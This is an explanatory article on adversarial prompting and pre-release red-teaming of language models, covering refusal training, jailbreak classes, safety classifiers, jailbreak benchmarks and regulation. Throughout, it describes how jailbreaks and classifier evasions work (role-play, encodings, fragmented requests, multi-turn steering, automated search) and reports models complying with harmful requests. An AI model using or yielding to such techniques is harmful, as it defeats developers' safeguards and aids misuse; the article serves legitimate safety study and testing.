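# Adversarial prompting as a pre-deployment safety test, and how it differs from public jailbreaking

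## What is adversarial prompting, and where does the practice come from?

Adversarial prompting means writing inputs intended to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model do something its developer has tried to prevent. The target is usually a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to hold conversations, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. An adversarial prompt may be designed to elicit abusive language, private data from the training text, or help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers, their contractors and government institutes write these prompts, with permission, to find failures that can be fixed before a model is released. Hobbyists, pranksters, independent researchers and criminals write them for models that the public can already use. Both groups use much the same techniques, which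 work because of how models learn to refuse requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, the largest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including unpleasant text. This stage doesn't teach it to refuse requests, which it learns later from examples. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early version of that process at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People tried to provoke a chatbot that gave two replies at each turn, and they picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, called a preference model, to score replies for harmlessness. They then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference model also had to reward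 helpfulness, because otherwise the chatbot could score well by refusing every request.

Developers can also steer a model with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message that sets out the model's role and limits. Writing one takes little effort, but it may achieve very little on its own. When Ganguli and colleagues prompted a plain model with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless conduct, their attackers reported no less success than they had without the prompt.

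A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's version developed. The older design checked the prompt and the reply separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking pieces of text, or by having the model reply in code words that made no sense without the prompt. The newer design judges the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It screens all traffic with a check on the model's internal activity that uses very little computing power, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the newer system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the older one.

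Classifiers flag some harmless requests, and the number of these false positives depends on how strict the developer makes the classifiers. In its notes on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests, many of them benign, that the classifiers block because they too closely resemble dangerous ones. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When it later added a stricter classifier, it accepted that the classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology restrictions pass the conversation to a weaker model and display a notice to the user.

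Developers use the term "safeguards" for everything that keeps a model from assisting harm, which also includes limits on who gets access and monitoring of conversations after the fact. Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute's testers had still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

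### Why the wording matters

A model that usually declines a direct request for something forbidden may comply when the same request is put another way. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced this inconsistency to two weaknesses in safety training, and later papers still cite that explanation.

Wei and colleagues called one weakness "competing objectives". A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. The researchers added instructions about the form of the reply that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 25% of a set of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% when the researchers asked plainly. When they reversed the instructions to invite an apology, it complied with none, which showed that the effect came from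 the content of the instructions and not merely from the extra text.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, including rare languages, ciphers and computer encodings. A model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. When Wei and colleagues put their requests into a standard computer encoding and asked for answers in the same form, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the encoded text.

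Combined attacks worked far more often than single ones. The strongest combination drew answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the 32 requests and from Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 81%, and for every request at least one of the attacks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked on it. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so their figures measure how often the models failed to refuse rather than how dangerous the answers were.

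Those models are long out of date, but the explanation has remained more useful than the numbers. It is still an inference, because outsiders could not inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their systems. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for such failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it as the basis for compound attacks, on the conjecture that techniques that fail individually can succeed together by making the prompt less like anything in the safety training.

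### Jailbreaks, broad and narrow

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks differ greatly in seriousness, and much of the difference comes from their breadth. A universal jailbreak unlocks most prohibited requests in a whole domain, such as chemical weapons, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few behaviours. Breadth matters because causing serious harm tends to take several steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help an attacker with one step but not the next.

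Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that succeeds consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but their headline result uses a stricter requirement of detailed answers to all eight of their test questions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes it more loosely as a method that can "very broadly bypass" the safeguards. A developer's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which threshold the developer used.

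Prompt injection is a different attack. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

Most jailbreaks belong to one or more of these classes:

- Role-play asks the model to answer as a character, or inside a story, to which the usual limits supposedly do not apply, as in the "Do Anything Now" prompts that early ChatGPT users passed around.
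- Disguised wording conceals the request through encoding, translation, euphemism or fragmentation.
- Gradual multi-turn steering opens with innocent conversation and approaches the forbidden matter in small steps; *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on multi-turn testing, cites the Crescendo attack of Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) among its forerunners.
- Automated search leaves the labour to software, which writes and tries large numbers of prompts and keeps those that work.

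NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which summarises an interview study with dozens of practitioners, divides the practice more finely, into 35 techniques. Some of them make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised a set of hard science questions in two ways, Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. The wide gap between the two suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

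### From war games to language models

The term "red teaming", for organised attacks on one's own side, comes from the military. In the early 1960s American planners, some of them at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. The colours may be older. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace them to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. They write that the practice entered computing in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified systems, and that hired "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. A security red team attacks with the owner's consent, stays within limits set beforehand and reports how it got in.

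Researchers adapted the idea to language models in two 2022 papers, one with language models as the attackers and the other with people. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, noted that human testers are expensive and overlook failures. They cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into racist tweets, as a warning. They had one language model write questions and a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answer them, while a classifier flagged offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. When the researchers then rewarded the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40%, but it kept repeating one successful approach, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Automated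 attackers still face this trade-off between success and variety. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing, partly because a biased classifier would miss whole kinds of failure.

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make a chatbot behave badly. They collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions: a plain model, one with a safety prompt, one trained with RLHF, and one that generated 16 replies and showed only the two with the best harmlessness scores. The last version resisted attack best overall, though often by being evasive. The main finding was that only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger.

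That finding is weaker than it appears in the paper's abstract. It holds for the harmlessness score but not for the attackers' own ratings of their success, which showed no clear trend with size. The score also came from the preference model used to train the RLHF chatbots, so the test partly graded them on the same measure they had been trained to maximize. Human ratings were not a reliable alternative. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement on what counted as a success was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

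The crowdworkers' testing also had gaps. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained on plenty of code. It was unclear whether the workers could tell an accurate answer about explosives from a worthless one. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found role-play attacks that are missing from the released collection. Larger models were still vulnerable to some attacks, as GPT-4 was to encoded requests a year later.

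### A dispute over the word

In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models in a "red team" competition that the White House co-hosted at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later questioned the label. A security red team imitates a real intruder, but typing prompts into a chatbot is closer to stress testing, according to "some experts" whom CSET cites. Using "red-teaming" to mean only prompting also leaves out stolen models, poisoned training data and every AI system that takes no written prompts. CSET worried that a law requiring red-teaming without defining it would let each company choose what to do.

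The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines red-teaming broadly as any structured probing of AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. It expects testers to examine data and applications as well as a model's outputs. Its four case studies, which include OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4, are narrower, and all consist mainly of people or programs questioning a model.

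NVIDIA also defines red-teaming broadly but divides it into two kinds. Security red-teaming looks for attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, including prompt injection, while content-based red-teaming looks for unwanted outputs, usually through jailbreaks. This division answers most of CSET's complaint, provided that testers state which kind they have done. NVIDIA's history of the practice is less reliable. NVIDIA says that red-teaming began in 2023 and is manual, but the work of Perez and colleagues contradicts both claims. Majumdar and colleagues define red-teaming most broadly, as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

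Developers and governments now routinely use "red-teaming" for tests that consist of prompts, so a definition that excluded those tests would be confusing. CSET is still right that a model which withstands hostile prompts may be easy to steal. From here on, "red-teaming" means an organised attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find failures so that the owner can fix them. By this definition, most of NVIDIA's interviewees, who included hobbyists and artists, were not red-teaming, because they had nobody's permission. Adversarial prompting is one method of red-teaming. An authorised test is adversarial prompting that the developer has permitted, within an agreed scope and with a duty to report. A jailbreak that someone finds or uses on a released model without such an agreement is a public jailbreak, whatever the person's motives.

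## Why attack a model before release instead of only asking it ordinary questions?

Most tests of a language model are benchmarks, in which a developer asks the model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. A safety benchmark made of ordinary requests gives a useful estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. But that average matters very little to attackers, who need only one wording that works.

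### The average and the worst case

Suppose 1.2 billion people each send a chatbot ten messages a week, and it fails badly on one message in ten million. It would then fail badly 1,200 times among the 12 billion messages it receives each week. A tester who tried 10,000 typical messages would have only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing any of these failures.

The calculation so far assumes that users cause failures only by accident. But a wording that causes a failure once will often cause it again, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it. The figure of one in ten million is irrelevant to that attacker, because it measures how often ordinary users happen on such a wording, not how hard it is to find deliberately.

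Let h(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to an input x. An ordinary benchmark estimates the mean of h(x) over the inputs people typically send, while a red team looks for the largest h(x) among the inputs an attacker could write. The mean can be tiny while the maximum is close to 1, because the worst inputs may be so odd that ordinary users hardly ever send them. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely complied with plain harmful requests but nearly always complied when they used their strongest combination of attacks.

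Ordinary questions can also make a dangerous model look harmless. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen gets the same safety score as a model that cannot explain it. But an attacker who gets past the refusal can extract whatever dangerous information the model has. Testers therefore have to defeat the refusals or work with a version of the model that lacks them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies and reports that seven state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do.

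### Measuring the gap

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops shared benchmarks for the AI industry, has tried to measure how model safety differs between ordinary and hostile conditions. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a draft published in October 2025. The work began with 1,200 prompts from an existing MLCommons safety benchmark, covering twelve kinds of harm. Some imitate a naive user and others a knowledgeable one.

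Each model first answered the original prompts. Software then rewrote every prompt with every tactic in a set of known jailbreaks, including role-play, encodings and translation, and the model answered those versions too. In both rounds, the same second language model marked each answer as safe or unsafe by the same standard. MLCommons calls the drop in the percentage of safe answers the "Resilience Gap", so a model whose safe answers fall from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points.

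The researchers ran the test on 39 models that anyone can download. They chose the models from a popular public ranking, skipped any that failed to run, and withheld the names of the rest. They also ran a smaller trial on five models that accept pictures.

| Prompts | Safe answers, ordinary prompts | Safe answers, under attack | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text prompts (39 models) | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |
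| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| Text with pictures (5 models) | 83.3% | 58.0% | 25.3 |

All 39 text models scored worse under attack. Among the twelve categories, the drop was smallest for sexual content, perhaps because the models already gave so many unsafe answers to the ordinary prompts. MLCommons also converts scores into five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Its results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, shows that 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades. Five of those six fell from "Good" to "Poor", and a buyer who saw only the ordinary score would not have known this.

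The judge is the weak part of the design. In a check on 921 items rewritten with the same attack tactics, it passed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and failed 29.7% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would pass only 70.3% of answers even if all of them were safe, yet it passed an average of 79.9% of the models' answers to ordinary prompts. Perhaps the items in the check were harder than those in the benchmark. Or perhaps the judge is stricter with answers to rewritten prompts, in which case some of the 20-point gap comes from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues concede that the error rates are too high for a finished benchmark but argue that the judge is consistent enough to grade models against each other.

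The headline figure is best read as an average over hostile prompts, not a worst case. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, including some that barely work. All but one cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, while the least effective had a negligible effect overall. In the trial with pictures, one tactic worked every time against one model and never against another. An attacker would try several tactics and keep whichever worked on the target. Goel and colleagues say they are not assessing risk, since an attacker has to succeed only once. Still, an average over hostile prompts is much closer to what a developer needs than an average over ordinary ones.

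The benchmark also uses only single prompts, and conversations can give very different results. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a report from a company that sells AI security products, compares the two on 15 models. Moving from single prompts to several turns raised the attack success rate (the share of attacks that worked) from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate fell by almost 35 percentage points. A developer can't infer one rate from the other, so has to test both ways.

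MLCommons planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in February it released version 0.7, which contained a method and a classification of attacks but no scores for any model. In the announcement, MLCommons explains that informal collections of attacks differ between organisations, which makes results hard to reproduce or to defend to an auditor. The new classification puts each attack in exactly one category, according to how it works on the model. MLCommons also recommends checking the judge separately for each family of attacks, because an overall error rate can hide poor performance on one family. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as the draft release.

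These results exclude models available only through their developers' own services. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested four such models and published the results in July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its measure is closer to the worst case because it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 in Grok's weakest domain. The cost of a jailbreak is a more reasonable standard than perfect resistance, which no system tested by the UK AI Security Institute has achieved.

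### Why the attack comes before release

All of these tests used models that were already public, but one reason to attack a model earlier is that repairs are less disruptive before release. The developer can then retrain the model, add a classifier or drop a feature without anyone outside the company noticing. After release, people have built their work on the model, and a repair such as the stricter classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 can disrupt that work.

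A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off after release, as the US government directed Anthropic to do with Fable 5. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't do this to the copies other people hold. Those people can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and they can train it further. Goel and colleagues list retraining on malicious data among the known ways to weaken a model's defences. For such a model, a pre-release test is the last point at which the developer can keep the weights private. The test should therefore include retraining as well as prompts, since resistance to prompts is weak evidence of how an altered copy will behave.

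The other reason is that the result can affect whether the developer releases the model. Most large developers have promised in writing that it will. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve company policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. That count dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. A typical policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make severe harm more likely, and requires safeguards for each.

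Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can't know whether they do until somebody has tried hard to get around them, so keeping that promise depends on adversarial testing. For the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, so waiting until just before launch to test them would be too late.

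### What governments require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

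Article 55 does not specify how hard the testers must try. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds some detail. In an extract that METR reproduces, signatories commit to defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so the company can check for it as its models improve. California's Senate Bill 53 takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and to comply with it. A company that writes demanding tests into its framework must carry them out, but it largely chooses its own thresholds.

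The United States has no federal equivalent. In the spring of 2026, some officials talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before sale. On 2 June, Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both the signed text and a May draft rule out mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

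The order created a voluntary scheme instead of an approval process. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that federal agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision lies with the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body. This is narrower than red-teaming in the EU's sense. A model can score very high on a cyber benchmark whether its safeguards are strong or useless, because the benchmark measures what the model can do.

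Commentators disagree on how long before release the scheme applies. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes a period of up to 30 days for the government to assess a model before its release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who would also get early access. On BGR's reading, the order sets no waiting period before a public launch.

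The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A secret benchmark has the advantage that developers can't train their models to pass it. Secrecy about the whole framework is harder to justify, because outsiders can't judge whether the review would catch anything.

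On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that relies on the companies to police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. As Baker Botts describes them, none of the four specifically requires anyone to attack a model before release, and the accord has no formal enforcement. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

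The government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is poorly equipped to fill the gap. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press compares it with the federal road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards for manufacturers. A crash test shows how a car performs in the worst case, and a record of ordinary trips without accidents would not be an acceptable substitute.

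### Could the public do the testing instead?

One objection to attacking a model before release is that the public will test it better than any laboratory, because millions of users try things that a hired team would never think of. A developer can also release a model to a few customers, then to more, and fix faults as they appear. This objection has considerable merit. Hired testers do leave gaps, as Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers did with malicious code. Goel and colleagues found that a model's score depends heavily on which tactics the testers choose, and they want the choice to reflect how attackers behave in practice. Testers learn much about that behavior from models already released to the public.

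But members of the public have no duty to report what they find. Someone who wants a jailbreak for a crime has good reason to keep it secret, so the developer may be slowest to learn of the failures it most needs to know about. Staged release also depends on being able to go back a stage, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. And even before the first stage, the developer needs some evidence to decide which customers get the model and with which safeguards.

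The strength of the objection depends on the harm. If the likely failure is a rude or foolish answer from a model that the developer can correct the same day, a small release may well be the most efficient way to find it. That reasoning fails for help with a biological weapon, where one success could be catastrophic. Most company policies combine the two approaches. METR describes a usual pattern of evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards.

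The complaint that testing delays useful products is also partly right. Much of the bargaining over the US order was about how long the government could have a model. BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days, that some in the industry wanted 14, and that the signed order set 30. Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack. While a model that is good at finding software flaws is being tested, the people who repair those flaws can't use it. The order's provision for trusted partners, which aims to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, partly addresses this by letting some defenders start early.

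Still, much of the testing can be quick. Software can write and send known attacks, and a model can do the first round of judging. If outsiders can break a model for less than $300, its developer could probably have found the same weakness for a similar sum. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed, so a developer that skips this work saves very little time. The slow part is expert work on the most capable models, where both the danger and the disadvantages of delay are greatest. A developer that tests these models carefully also risks losing customers to a rival that tests less. A voluntary scheme leaves this incentive to test less in place, whereas a duty like the one in Article 55 applies to the rival as well.

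## How is an authorised red-team test run, from scope to release decision?

An authorised test starts with a decision about what to look for and should end with a decision about release. In between, the developer picks testers, gives them some version of the model, grades their findings, makes repairs and lets them try again. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI arranges most of these steps, several of which overlap or repeat in practice. A mistake in an early step is hard to notice later, because when the final report doesn't mention a harm, readers can't tell whether the harm doesn't exist or nobody looked for it.

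### Deciding what to look for

The developer's own staff usually set the scope, since they are the first to see what a new model can do. They begin with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. Ahmad and colleagues recommend asking, for each area of testing, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In cybersecurity, for instance, testers might ask whether the model changes an attack's speed, its cost or the expertise it requires.

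Staff then turn the threat model into something a tester can score. The Frontier Model Forum describes how Anthropic did this for biological weapons in 2023. Working with specialists, the company listed the most worrying ways to misuse a model and the obstacles that currently stop people, then wrote tasks to test whether the model removed those obstacles. This step produces a list of prohibited outcomes, often with a short set of test questions. For its newer classifiers, Anthropic used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fixed set makes attacks easy to compare, but eight questions can't cover such a large domain.

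*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises and found that broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. The organisers hoped that a broad goal would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to provoke.

A precise list can still have gaps. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate collections of adversarial prompts, and concluded that these practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out context, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, advice on fasting may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder, and a test prompt that doesn't specify the user can't distinguish the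 two cases.

### Choosing the testers

In August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. It chose 41 researchers and industry professionals with experience in areas where earlier models had caused trouble or where users were showing more interest. The Frontier Model Forum lists 13 main fields, including nuclear risk, chemistry, law, education and healthcare. The experts tested early versions of the model and later ones with unfinished safeguards, and OpenAI used the results of each round to decide what to test next. OpenAI reduced many of the risks they found, but some remained, and the Forum says the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

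Domain experts can tell a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one, but they may not know how to get past a refusal. Anthropic therefore taught its biosecurity specialists to jailbreak the model, and they spent more than 150 hours on the work over six months. Crowdworkers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but those in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had only 30 to 50 minutes per task, so harms that take longer to provoke may have gone untested.

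A developer's own staff can start testing earliest and can see company secrets, but they may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release that their employer wants. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, though they usually lack the power to enforce it. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams, with some way of holding the developer to account for how it responds to their recommendations. Government institutes also bring knowledge of intelligence work and cyberattacks that few companies could match.

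### What the testers can reach

Testers can learn what a model is able to do from an early version without safeguards, but that version is awkward to use and may perform worse than the finished one. A later version with some safeguards shows whether the refusal training works. Adding the classifiers brings the test closer to the real product, but monitoring and account bans may still be missing. Only the released product has every safeguard, and by then the public can already use it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore advise choosing the version that suits the question being tested.

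Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute several versions of its systems at once, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers received prototypes of the company's classifiers before they went live, and models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully guarded. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave them design documents, a record of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited content and real-time classifier scores.

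The scores are especially useful for adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves. An ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked a prompt, but a tester who sees a prompt's danger score fall from, say, 0.9 to 0.7 knows that the last change helped, even though the system still blocked the prompt.

With this access, the government testers found that false annotations in the text could get harmful material past an early classifier, a weakness that Anthropic patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole exchange in a form the classifiers did not detect. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Later the testers wrote software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal. Anthropic credits the more complex discoveries to repeated rounds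 of testing, with daily contact at critical times. This is the company's own account, and it omits the hours spent and the number of weaknesses found.

Giving testers this much access makes the test less realistic. A criminal has no design documents or live scores, so a jailbreak found using them may exaggerate the immediate danger. The extra help is still worth having for finding weaknesses, since it makes up for some of the time that real attackers will have after release. To estimate risk, the developer also needs a test under the conditions a real attacker would face.

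Time is often the tighter limit. The longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks for both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. By comparison, the one complete universal jailbreak of an Anthropic prototype took 100 hours to find, or two and a half working weeks for one person.

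### What the testers are asked to do

The developer also writes instructions, which may describe the model, its safeguards and the harms of most interest. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the wording changes the results. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some contained complete worked attacks, and others did not define what would count as harm.

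The researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added the manufacture of a particular poison. The same attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them automatically and tried them on five downloadable models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, which another model graded.

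Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the narrowest. Short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) did better than those of medium length (14.9%). Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without). The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may prompt a refusal.

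A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better test, because broad instructions let the attacker choose an easy harm. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% when the instructions were more specific. A developer worried about one poison should still name it in the instructions, because many failed attempts at that poison are more informative than some successes at something milder.

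The effects are also fairly small. In the researchers' statistical model, the features of the instructions explain about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target model, the kind of harm and the original template raises this only to about 10%. The attackers were programs following instructions meant for people, who might respond differently. With only five original templates, the apparent benefit of examples could come from something else that those templates share. One model did all the grading. But the main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least a description of them, with any success rate. This is sensible even if the effect is small, because readers can't interpret a low success rate without knowing what the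 testers were looking for.

### Attacking and grading

Testers usually write a few promising prompts by hand, and a model generates many variations. OpenAI asks its testers to record each finding with the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. These records can later become automated tests. However, the severity ratings may be no more consistent than those of Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers.

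In the attack stage of testing for Anthropic's newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find a single technique that would draw detailed answers to all eight weapons questions. For each question, a language model listed the details a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it included at least half as many of these details as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

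The researchers tested four designs in this way, ending with the one they considered ready for general use:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, which checked prompts and replies separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that read both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
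| Final system, which also read the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system had the lowest rate of serious failures of any design the company had tested. The one high-risk vulnerability must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions. If it worked consistently, it would count as universal under the looser of the paper's two definitions.

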